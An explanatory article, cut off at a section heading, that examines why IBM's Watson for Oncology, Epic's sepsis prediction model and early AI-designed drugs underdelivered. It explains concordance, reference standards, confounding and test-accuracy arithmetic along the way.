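# Why early flagship medical AI disappointed: cancer advice, sepsis alerts and AI-discovered drugs

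## What was promised, and how a medical claim is checked

Medical artificial intelligence is software that finds patterns in health data, or in examples that doctors supply, and uses them to diagnose or predict illness, suggest a treatment or design a drug. Between 2011 and 2026, three uses of it were promoted especially heavily. IBM sold a cancer adviser called Watson. Epic Systems added an alarm for sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, to the software that keeps patient records for hundreds of American hospitals. Young companies, Exscientia and Recursion among the best known, set out to find medicines faster and more cheaply than the drug industry could. The most famous product of each kind delivered much less than its promoters had promised.

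The promoters usually had numbers, and the trouble was seldom that the numbers were false. They measured something other than what patients needed.

### The promises

In February 2011, Watson, a system IBM had built to answer questions in ordinary English, won a three-day tournament of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for the two human champions, according to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*. The next day IBM (2011) announced that it would take the technology into healthcare with Nuance, a speech-recognition company. The partners planned to use it to help with diagnosis and treatment, and expected the first products within 18 to 24 months.

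Cancer became the showcase. In March 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to build an "outcome and evidence-based decision support system" that would give oncologists anywhere detailed treatment options for an individual patient. A system that learned from outcomes would draw on records of which patients lived longer on which treatment. The need was real, as Mark Kris, one of the hospital's lung specialists, pointed out that 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialized centers. By early 2013, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and could sift 1.5 million patient records, outcomes included, "in a matter of seconds". That October MD Anderson (2013), a cancer center in Houston, said it was using Watson for its "mission to eradicate cancer".

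Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). An earlier alarm therefore looks clearly beneficial. At North Oaks, a Louisiana hospital group, Epic's software reads more than 80 data points from a patient's record, recalculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Louisiana health system detects sepsis onset with Epic EHR tool*. In March 2019 Epic (2019) announced that Lee Health, a Florida hospital group that used its model, had cut sepsis mortality by 20% since 2015. Epic's *Reducing Sepsis Mortality by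 18% Using Machine Learning* reports an 18% reduction at North Oaks, with antibiotics reaching patients 30 minutes sooner. Two of the company's clinicians wrote in Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that the model identified more patients correctly, with fewer alerts, than the older screening criteria, which a woman in labor can meet without being ill.

The drug companies promised speed and volume. Recursion's founders, then at the University of Utah, wanted to find new uses for old drugs by photographing diseased human cells and having software pick out the compounds that made them look normal again. Their target was 100 drugs in 10 years, according to Drug Discovery and Development's *Startup Aims to Develop 100 Drugs in 10 Years* (2014). The chief executive still cited "our goal of 100 treatments by 2025" in Recursion's *Medicinal Chemistry Leaders Drs. Phil Carpino and Mike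 Genin* (2018). Exscientia, a Scottish company, said it had already produced molecules good enough for preclinical development in about a quarter of the usual time and at a quarter of the cost, according to University of Dundee's *Exscientia enters strategic drug discovery collaboration with GSK* (2017). In January 2020, Exscientia and the Japanese firm Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced DSP-1181, a compound they had designed together for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, against a typical 4.5 years, and Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, called the compound's entry into human trials "a key milestone in drug discovery" in University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020).

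One day later, BioCentury's *AI strengthens grip on low hanging fruit* (2020) objected that the hype confused doing familiar chemistry faster with making drugs fail less often. The figures in the announcements were for time, money and number of molecules, not failure rates. A co-founder of BenevolentAI, another of these companies, later conceded in an interview for Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* that speed and cost were the easiest improvements to show, and that better odds of success would take the longest.

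### Ground truth, reference standard, label, proxy

Suppose a 64-year-old man has a shadow on a lung scan. The shadow either is or isn't cancer, and that fact is the **ground truth**, whether or not anyone ever finds out.

To find out whether the shadow is cancer, a doctor draws out some tissue with a needle, and a pathologist looks at the cells under a microscope. This biopsy is the **reference standard**, meaning that a study treats its result as the right answer. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and keeps the term "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. For cancer, a biopsy comes close enough to that for most purposes, but the needle can miss the tumor, and pathologists sometimes read the same slide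 differently. One remedy for such disagreement, described in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025), is to have several pathologists read the slide and take a majority vote.

Someone then records the result in the hospital's database as a code for lung cancer. If a company trains a model on that database, the code is the **label**, the answer the model learns to reproduce. The model learns the label even if a clerk entered the wrong code or the doctor never ordered the biopsy.

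AI developers often call the reference standard behind their labels "ground truth", a usage that *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026) describes for the diagnosis of endometriosis. The term obscures the fact that the labels can be wrong. If an expert radiologist labels the training scans, the best the model can do is repeat that radiologist's opinion every time. Suppose the radiologist is right on 90 scans out of 100. Scored against those labels, a model that was right on all 100 scans would get 90%, while a model that gave the radiologist's answer every time, including the ten mistakes, would get 100%.

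The fourth term is a **proxy**, something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome we care about. Our patient's biopsy is positive and he has chemotherapy. He wants to live longer and feel well, but that takes years to observe, so his doctors measure whether the tumor has shrunk after two months. Shrinkage is the proxy, and it can mislead because a tumor can shrink without the patient living any longer.

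*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) describes how doctors in the 1990s began to correct two habits: basing decisions on the opinions of individual experts, and running trials that measured intermediate results, such as the level of a substance in the blood, instead of deaths from heart disease. It argues that medical AI has fallen back into both. It is an opinion paper, but it includes a survey of the data developers used to train their general-purpose medical models. Only some small models built purely from electronic health records had learned from treatments paired with what then happened to the patients.

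Sepsis has no definitive test comparable to a biopsy. "When it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not," Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, says in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Researchers have to pick a definition and apply it to the records afterwards, and the same alarm can look better or worse depending on which definition they pick.

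### The treatment nobody gave

Doctors can find out whether the man has cancer, but they can't check afterward whether he got the right treatment for it. If he has surgery instead of chemotherapy with radiation and lives 14 months, no scan, blood test or autopsy can show how long he would have lived on the other treatment. It might have been nine months or five years. Statisticians call this missing result the counterfactual outcome.

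A randomized trial measures a treatment's average effect across a group, because no one can observe how the same patient would have fared with a different treatment. Doctors take 1,000 similar cancer patients and randomly assign 500 to surgery and 500 to the alternative. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, cancer stage and even traits nobody thought to measure, so each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other. If 300 of the surgical patients and 250 of the others are alive after two years, surgery raised two-year survival by about 10 percentage points, leaving aside differences due to chance.

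That result describes the group, and it is compatible with quite different effects on the people in it. In a group of 500, surgery might have saved 50 people who would otherwise have died and harmed nobody, or it might have saved 150 and killed 100 who would otherwise have lived. Both give the same 300 against 250, so the trial alone can't show which kind of patient our man is. Researchers can learn more by running trials on more closely matched patients, but each trial still compares groups.

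For many decisions there is no trial. Marisa Kollmeier, a radiation oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said while helping to train Watson on bladder cancer, "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision" (*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American). That leaves the judgment of experienced doctors, which may be excellent but which nobody can check patient by patient.

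The missing comparison also weakens Epic's mortality figures. Lee Health's sepsis mortality was 20% lower than in 2015, but nobody observed the same hospitals over the same years without the model. Staff there also got a ready-made treatment protocol and a detailed checklist, which might have saved lives on their own. If doctors had also started to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if no lives had been saved. The full 20% drop may be real, but a before-and-after figure can't show how much of it the model caused.

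### Scoring a test on 1,000 patients

Checking a claim about diagnosis or prediction takes its own arithmetic, which is easiest to follow in an invented example. A hospital tries a test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test does not flag them | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

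Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A nurse looking at an alert needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%.

Now give the same test to 1,000 patients of whom only 10 have the disease. Sensitivity is still 80%, so it flags 8 of them. Specificity is still 90%, so it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Of 107 alerts, 8 are right, and the positive predictive value has fallen to about 7%. The test hasn't got any worse. There are simply far more healthy people available to set it off. In general:

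positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease.

Most prediction models produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the hospital chooses the cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to judge a model without fixing a cutoff. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the first hospital there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The test flags only the sick patient in 64,800 of them and gives both patients the same result in 23,400, which count half. The AUC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85.

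The AUC is also 0.85 in the second hospital. AUC does not account for how rare the disease is, so a developer can report a high AUC for an alarm even when more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays but a low positive predictive value and many alerts.

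Sensitivity and specificity can shift too, since they depend on who is in the study. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) warns that a study which picks severe cases and leaves out patients who are hard to diagnose will make a test look better than it is. It also explains that diagnostic accuracy studies measure agreement between the test and the reference standard. The column headed "Have the disease" therefore counts people who have the disease according to the reference standard, and any errors in that standard affect every figure above.

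### What a drug trial tests

New medicines go through a longer series of checks. In the laboratory, chemists look for a molecule that acts on a chosen target in the body, usually a protein. DSP-1181, for example, activates one of the receptors for serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Only tests in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can show whether activating that receptor relieves the disorder.

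Trials in people come in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, often of healthy people, to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. Recursion's drug for the gut infection *C. diff*, for example, passed a study of 42 healthy volunteers, which could not show whether it cures the infection. Phase 2 is the first proper test of whether the drug has any effect in patients. Phase 3 is the large trial, usually randomized and often lasting years, that has to confirm the benefit. Santoro (2026), who writes on the economics of the business, puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million or often far more for Phase 3. AI has mostly sped up the work before these trials, though Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for a lung-scarring disease, produced positive Phase 2 results in 2025. By the usual estimate,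 only 5% to 10% of drugs that enter human testing ever win approval, so the hardest part of development was still ahead after the "milestone" of January 2020.

Watson's supporters mostly reported how often it agreed with doctors. Epic's developers trained their first sepsis model to predict cases that clinicians had already recognized, according to Healthcare Innovation. Companies using AI to discover drugs measured how quickly they reached a molecule. The question for each is what its makers checked it against, and how far that was from the outcome that mattered to patients.

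## Agreement with experts: Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology came out of IBM's 2012 agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering. A doctor or nurse typed in a patient's age, cancer stage, test results and earlier treatments, then clicked "Ask Watson". The software marked possible treatments green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" or red for "not recommended", and attached journal articles to support its choices. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

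In September 2017, an investigation by STAT, an American medical news outlet, found that every Watson recommendation came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment should follow from them. Scientific American reprinted the investigation. A separate literature search found articles to go with each answer. These articles gave some users the impression that Watson had read the world's cancer research and drawn its own conclusions. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of thoracic oncology told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

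Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally gave taxanes only when it had. The study Watson attached was about patients whose cancer had spread there, and nothing on the screen explained the choice.

### What the doctors taught it

STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers and three oncologists hold a training session on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients and, in his experience, doesn't help them live longer. The alternative was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation. The evidence for both was thin, but the doctors still had to give each option a color rating. Andrew Seidman,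 one of the hospital's lead trainers, thought long experience was the next best thing to a trial and called the result "a very unapologetic bias".

In 2014 the hospital's doctors trained the system on records of past patients. IBM then switched to "synthetic" cases, which were patients the doctors made up to represent groups they had treated. The hospital gave two sensible reasons for the switch, that old records reflect old standards of care and that each shows only the treatment one patient got. But made-up patients have no outcomes for a system to learn from.

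According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), by July 2017 Watson had been trained on 635 lung cancer cases and 106 ovarian cancer cases, with one or two doctors supplying the answers for each type of cancer. When the trainers added real cases, they used them to reinforce their preferred treatments, not to teach Watson which patients had survived. In 2012 the partners had promised an "outcome and evidence-based" system. As late as spring 2018, John Kelly, the IBM senior vice president in charge of Watson, told an audience that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

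### The separate project in Houston

MD Anderson spent $62.1 million building its own adviser with Watson's technology before giving up. Auditors found that the hospital had skirted the University of Texas system's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit*. They also noted missed deadlines and "unusual payments", according to ITPro Today's *Dr. Watson gets benched at University of Texas' MD Anderson* (2017). The team targeted one type of leukemia, then another, then lung cancer. Planned pilots at two other hospitals never happened, according to a Forbes report excerpted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, blames poor leadership and suspects that outside hospitals balked at uploading their patients' records to MD Anderson's system.

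Those findings concern money and management, not whether the adviser gave good advice. Lynda Chin, who led the project, described a problem that better management would not have solved. Her team wanted Watson to learn which patients do well on which treatment, which the New York version never attempted. Watson first struggled with the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records, and then had too few patients to learn from. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer, she told STAT, is "still not a very big number". In a hypothetical split of those patients by four stages, five genetic types and five treatments, the 100 combinations would average 100 patients each, and doctors would not have assigned any of them to their treatment at random.

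### Ninety-three percent

IBM and its customers mostly tested Watson for Oncology by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the decision of a particular group of doctors. The group was usually a tumor board, made up of specialists who meet to agree on a patient's treatment.

The best-known result came from Manipal, a hospital group in India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's recommendations for 638 breast cancers with those of the tumor board at Manipal's cancer center in Bengaluru and reported 93% concordance. Three of the authors worked for IBM and a fourth had retired from it.

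Watson and the board agreed in 73% of cases at first. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave all its advice in 2016. Since treatments had changed in the meantime, the board reconsidered the cases where they had disagreed, without knowing what Watson had advised, and agreement rose to 93%. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a December 2016 post that gives an earlier figure of 90%, presents the rise as proof that Watson "has stayed up-to-speed with the science as it has evolved".

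Coiera (2018), a health informatics researcher's critique in *Journal Review*, pointed out that this procedure could only raise the score. The board reconsidered about 172 disagreements, and about 128 of them became agreements, but it never reconsidered the other 466 cases. If it had changed its mind on one in ten of those, concordance would have been 86%. Coiera therefore relied on the 73%. That figure is probably too low, because it compares some decisions from 2014 with advice from 2016. A fair comparison would likely have fallen between 73% and the score after reconsideration.

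Coiera's other objection, about how the study counted matches, matters more. The study counted a match whenever the board's choice appeared in Watson's green or orange group. On the first pass, the board's treatment was green in only 46% of cases. The board chose one treatment while Watson produced a list, and the paper did not report how long the orange list was. A list of every standard treatment would match almost any board's choice but would not help doctors decide between them.

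Two oncology trainees also read each patient's record and converted it into the entries Watson needed. Nobody checked whether the two would have coded the same patient the same way, so some of the 93% agreement may be due to their coding.

### Green alone, or green and orange

The gap between the two ways of counting appears in many studies. In *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) studied 69 patients at a hospital in Incheon. The board followed the main American guidelines for 97.1% of them, and Watson did so for about nine in ten. Yet Watson's green choice matched the board's for only 46.4%. The guidelines allow several drug combinations for the same patient, so two advisers can both follow them and still disagree.

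*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. It reported 81.5% agreement with experts if Watson's "for consideration" options count as matches, and 52.7% if only its "recommended" options do. The higher figure covers only 1,807 of the patients, because one study of 656 Koreans with colon cancer did not report its "for consideration" matches separately. That figure also appears to be an error, since the paper's own breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2%.

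The seven studies that reported every category give the cleanest comparison, covering 1,738 patients. Watson rated the doctors' choice green for 55.2% of these patients and orange for 28.9%, a total of 84.1%. It rated the choice red for 9.6% and did not offer it for the remaining 6.3%. About one patient in six therefore got a treatment that Watson advised against or left out. Concordance does not measure whether the doctors' choice or Watson's was better for the patient.

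The widest survey, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, July 2026), covers 26 studies of Watson. It gives a range of agreement from 23.2%, for 95 Korean breast cancer patients, to 95.8%, for 24 Chinese women with ovarian cancer. However, one of its tables lists a lower figure, 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer.

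| Patients | Reported by | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 638 breast cancers, India, first pass | Coiera | 46% | 73% |
| The same cases after the second review | Wu and colleagues | 62% | 93% |
| 69 colorectal cancers, South Korea | Kim and colleagues | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| 310 lung cancers, China | Wu and colleagues | 34.5% | 85.2% |
| 1,738 mixed cancers, seven studies | Zhou and colleagues | 55.2% | 84.1% |

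Much simpler software agreed with experts at least as often as Watson did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed programs that turn published guidelines into a flowchart. One of these, EasyOncology, matched a German tumor board on 99% of 1,873 prostate cancers, 93.6% of them with its first-line recommendation.

### Why hospitals disagreed with it

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson, agreed with it in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that houses the oncology department, told STAT that Watson put too much weight on American studies and too little on studies from other countries.

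Money and drug approvals explain many of the disagreements elsewhere. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. After the insurer began to pay for biologic drugs for colon cancer, doctors started using them, but Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. Its concordance with doctors for advanced disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

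Treatment guidelines also differ between countries. Chinese doctors often treat stomach cancer with a drug combination called SOX, which follows Japanese practice and which Watson did not offer. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study of 235 patients in Qingdao, found that adding SOX would have raised agreement between Watson and the doctors from 54.5% to 77.9%. For lung cancer, a study cited by Zhou and colleagues found that adding two drugs common in China would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

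Other disagreements arose from individual patients' conditions. Concordance was usually lower for older people and, except in lung cancer, for advanced disease, where there is less evidence and more depends on what a patient can tolerate. Zhou and colleagues describe a colon cancer patient for whom Watson ruled out a standard drug combination because of a poor kidney test. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later, and gave the combination after the result improved. Another patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The chemotherapy and radiation that Watson recommended might have spread the infection and killed him quickly, so his doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

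Hospitals could ask IBM to adapt the system. In Shanghai, Aikemu, Xue and colleagues reviewed their disagreements with Watson, sent IBM a list of changes and saw concordance rise in most groups of patients (*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, 2021). Some of the changes were real corrections, such as updating Watson to match guidelines that had dropped a drug. But if a hospital keeps adjusting Watson to match its doctors, the doctors only get their own opinions back. The manager of the Watson program at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok said his doctors saw no point in having Watson tell them which treatments they already used.

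### A perfect copy of a hospital

In a hypothetical case, someone can look up the best treatment for every patient. A hospital treats 1,000 people and picks the best treatment for 850 and a worse one for 150.

A machine that copies all 1,000 of the hospital's decisions, including the 150 mistakes, scores 100% for concordance. A better machine that corrects 100 of those mistakes and changes nothing else is right for 950 patients, but its concordance drops to 90%. A worse machine that repeats all 150 mistakes and adds 100 of its own is right for only 750 patients, and its concordance is also 90%.

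The example doesn't make concordance worthless. Call the hospital's share of right choices *h*, the machine's share *m* and the concordance *c*. The machine can only gain or lose on cases where it departs from the hospital, so the two shares can't differ by more than the share of departures:

|*m* − *h*| ≤ 1 − *c*

If the machine agrees with the board on 93% of patients, its accuracy is within seven percentage points of the board's. That could be useful to a generalist in a town with no oncologist. At 33% agreement, as in Copenhagen, the limit is 67 points, which is not very informative. These limits hold only if the machine names one treatment per patient. For Watson, that means counting only the green matches, which came to 62% at Manipal even after the second review, so the limit there is 38 points.

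Agreement rates also count all disagreements equally, from swapping one drug combination for another that works as well to giving a bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

Watson roughly reproduced the treatment preferences of a few doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, so its concordance in Bengaluru or Copenhagen mostly measured how far local practice differed from those preferences. There is a hint of this within the United States. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey chose treatments for a set of 88 patients. One of them had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years before, and 84% of her choices were green, Watson's "recommended" category, against 75% for her colleagues. With so few doctors and cases, the difference could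 be chance.

### Did agreement go with longer life?

Concordance would mean more if patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer, as they did in three Chinese studies. Tian and colleagues reported the most striking gap, with stomach cancer patients surviving an average of 30.0 months when their treatment matched the advice and 16.4 months when it did not.

The tumor board chose every treatment, and the researchers checked afterward whether Watson would have listed it. The study therefore compared patients who got a treatment on Watson's list with patients who got something else. A board may avoid the standard treatment because the patient is frail, the cancer is unusual or the family can't pay, and some of these reasons also shorten lives. Statisticians call this problem **confounding**.

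In Qingdao, 92% of the discordant patients had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 79% of the concordant ones. Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage, for how abnormal the tumor cells looked and for HER2, a protein that some tumors overproduce. After adjustment, the death rate at any given time was still about 63% lower in the concordant group. However, they did not adjust for whether patients could afford the recommended drug. Among patients with stage IV cancer, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

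Another reason for doubt is that 55 of the 107 discordant patients received SOX, which Tian and colleagues themselves consider about as safe and effective as the combination Watson offered. If that is right, about half of the discordant group got a treatment about as good as the one Watson would have listed, and the choice of drugs for these patients can't explain much of a gap of nearly 14 months.

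In Shanghai, the discordant patients also died sooner. Their median survival was 29 months, while more than half of the concordant patients were still alive when the study ended. Only about 23 of the 250 patients were discordant, and Aikemu and colleagues wrote that older age and more complicated disease probably played a crucial part. Wu and colleagues make the same point about the third study, of 175 colorectal patients, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower concordance and shorter survival.

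### Grading the doctors as well

Medicine had a better way to compare a machine with experts long before Watson. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics for severe infections. Its creator, Edward Shortliffe, later co-wrote the Manipal study. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN in the Journal of the American Medical Association.

Researchers collected ten prescriptions for each of ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain. One came from the computer program MYCIN, and one each from five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a doctor training in the specialty, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions graded all the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one came from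 a computer.

The graders found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists. Without the specialists' scores, MYCIN's result would look poor. Grading the specialists too showed how much experts disagree with one another, and so how high a score anyone could hope for. MYCIN was also not marked down for differing from the patient's doctors, as long as the graders approved of its choice.

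MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two favorable grades out of 80, too few to count as a real lead. The graders could also have shared a mistaken belief with the people they graded, and no patient was treated on MYCIN's advice, so the test could not show whether anyone would have recovered faster. Still, the researchers at Manipal could have run a similar test. They had the board reconsider its own decisions, when they could have sent outside oncologists unlabeled copies of Watson's first choice and the board's for each patient.

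### What Watson offered

Watson helped in some ways that concordance doesn't measure. In a Chinese study of colon cancer by Zhou and colleagues, getting a Watson report took an average of 7.3 minutes, compared with 15.5 minutes for a tumor board consultation. S.P. Somashekhar, the surgeon who led the Manipal study, said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients met with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's answers. The head of the program said that junior doctors found it easier to challenge their seniors because everyone could see the survival figures.

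The strongest example is UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital, which had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who ran the Watson program at Bumrungrad and whose company was the majority owner of the Mongolian hospital. Watson should be compared there with a generalist who has little cancer training. Even a rough copy of Memorial Sloan Kettering's advice could plausibly be better than that doctor's, provided the hospital could get the drugs and someone entered the patient's details correctly. No one published figures on how the patients fared, and the near-perfect agreement doesn't show whether Watson's advice was good, because the doctors were simply following it.

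To measure this kind of help, McNamara and colleagues asked ten oncologists who didn't specialize in breast cancer to choose treatments, first unaided and then with Watson's advice and data on similar patients. The share of their choices that Watson rated green or orange rose from 75.5% to 95.3%, which they describe as an improvement in treatment decisions. But the study judged the choices by Watson's own ratings, so the result shows that these doctors took the advice, not that the advice was better than their original choices.

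One patient in the study was 85, with a large tumor and cancer in five lymph nodes. Watson recommended hormone treatment alone, but all three breast cancer specialists independently chose the same chemotherapy. The study would have counted a non-specialist as improving for switching to Watson's answer, but not for siding with the three specialists.

### Inside IBM

Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, co-wrote the Manipal study. In June and July 2017 he gave two presentations to the division's managers, and STAT obtained parts of them a year later. Norden reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", found by IBM's medical staff and by customers. In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The label for bevacizumab warns against giving it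 to patients with serious bleeding because the bleeding can become fatal.

He wrote that IBM had chosen the number of training cases "without statistical input" and that the New York doctors' advice sometimes strayed from national guidelines. He added that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings ...". He also thought it was too late for a rigorous study, since Watson was already on sale and a bad result could be "embarrassing at best". Regulators did not require such a study. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases.

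Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bleeding patient was part of a system test, not a real person, and that the slides reflected a robust development process. The documents did not mention harm to any patient. IBM said it had released 11 new versions in the past year, with national guidelines for several cancers, and that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology. Three weeks later, Kelly gave 230 as the total for all three of IBM's cancer products, which together had reached 84,000 patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). He said published research and user feedback had shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions. Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than a dozen partners and customers that had by then stopped or cut back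 their cancer projects with Watson. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and software business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### Language models on the same test

Hospitals and researchers have since turned to general-purpense language models such as ChatGPT for the same job, and they still mostly test them by agreement with experts. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies of language models as advisers to tumor boards, with between 10 and 171 patients each, and all of them scored the model by how closely it agreed with the board. This is partly because the review included only studies that measured agreement or accuracy against a board, usual practice or a guideline. Its search also ended in February 2025, so it can't show that nobody has tried anything else. But the review, published in mid-2026, still uses concordance as its main outcome. Agreement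 is sometimes also called accuracy. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of earlier systems, reports concordance rates in its main table.

Language models' scores vary even more than Watson's. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with a German breast cancer board 16% of the time in a study of 10 patients. GPT-4 scored 60% in one study of 20 breast cancer patients and 90% in another of the same size. These samples are too small for precise estimates. A score of 12 matches out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. In the largest study, of 171 prostate cancer patients, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored 93%. All of these models are several generations old.

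Some researchers also adjusted their instructions to the models until agreement improved, or added the relevant guidelines, which raised agreement further. This makes a model more useful to a hospital that wants its guidelines applied consistently, but it doesn't show whether the model would have found a better treatment in cases the guidelines don't cover.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the cases of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare group of cancers. They report that expert raters found substantial agreement with the board. They also recorded what went wrong: invented information, treatments in the wrong order and different choices of chemotherapy. Other doctors can use that list to judge which disagreements would have hurt patients.

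## Predicting a recorded diagnosis: the Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals judged Watson by whether it agreed with their doctors, and Epic judged its first sepsis model against hospital records. Those records also depend on doctors' judgment, because a record of sepsis exists mostly when a doctor suspected sepsis, ordered tests and treatment, and wrote it down. A model can therefore match the records well without giving doctors new information.

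Sepsis has no definitive test, mainly because doctors can rarely prove directly that an infection is causing a patient's organs to fail. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, common signs include fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count, all of which occur in other conditions. A blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, takes a day or more and often comes back negative in people with sepsis. Lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, rises in sepsis but also after a seizure or heavy bleeding.

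*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) covers a hospital where a team of experts confirmed every sepsis case as it happened. In some departments, several routine blood markers, including white cell count, did not distinguish septic from non-septic patients. Only lactate was consistently linked with sepsis in all nine departments.

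Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, after building it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health organizations. The model combines many weak signs of sepsis by giving each item in the record a fixed weight, adding up the weights and converting the total into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

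### What counts as a case

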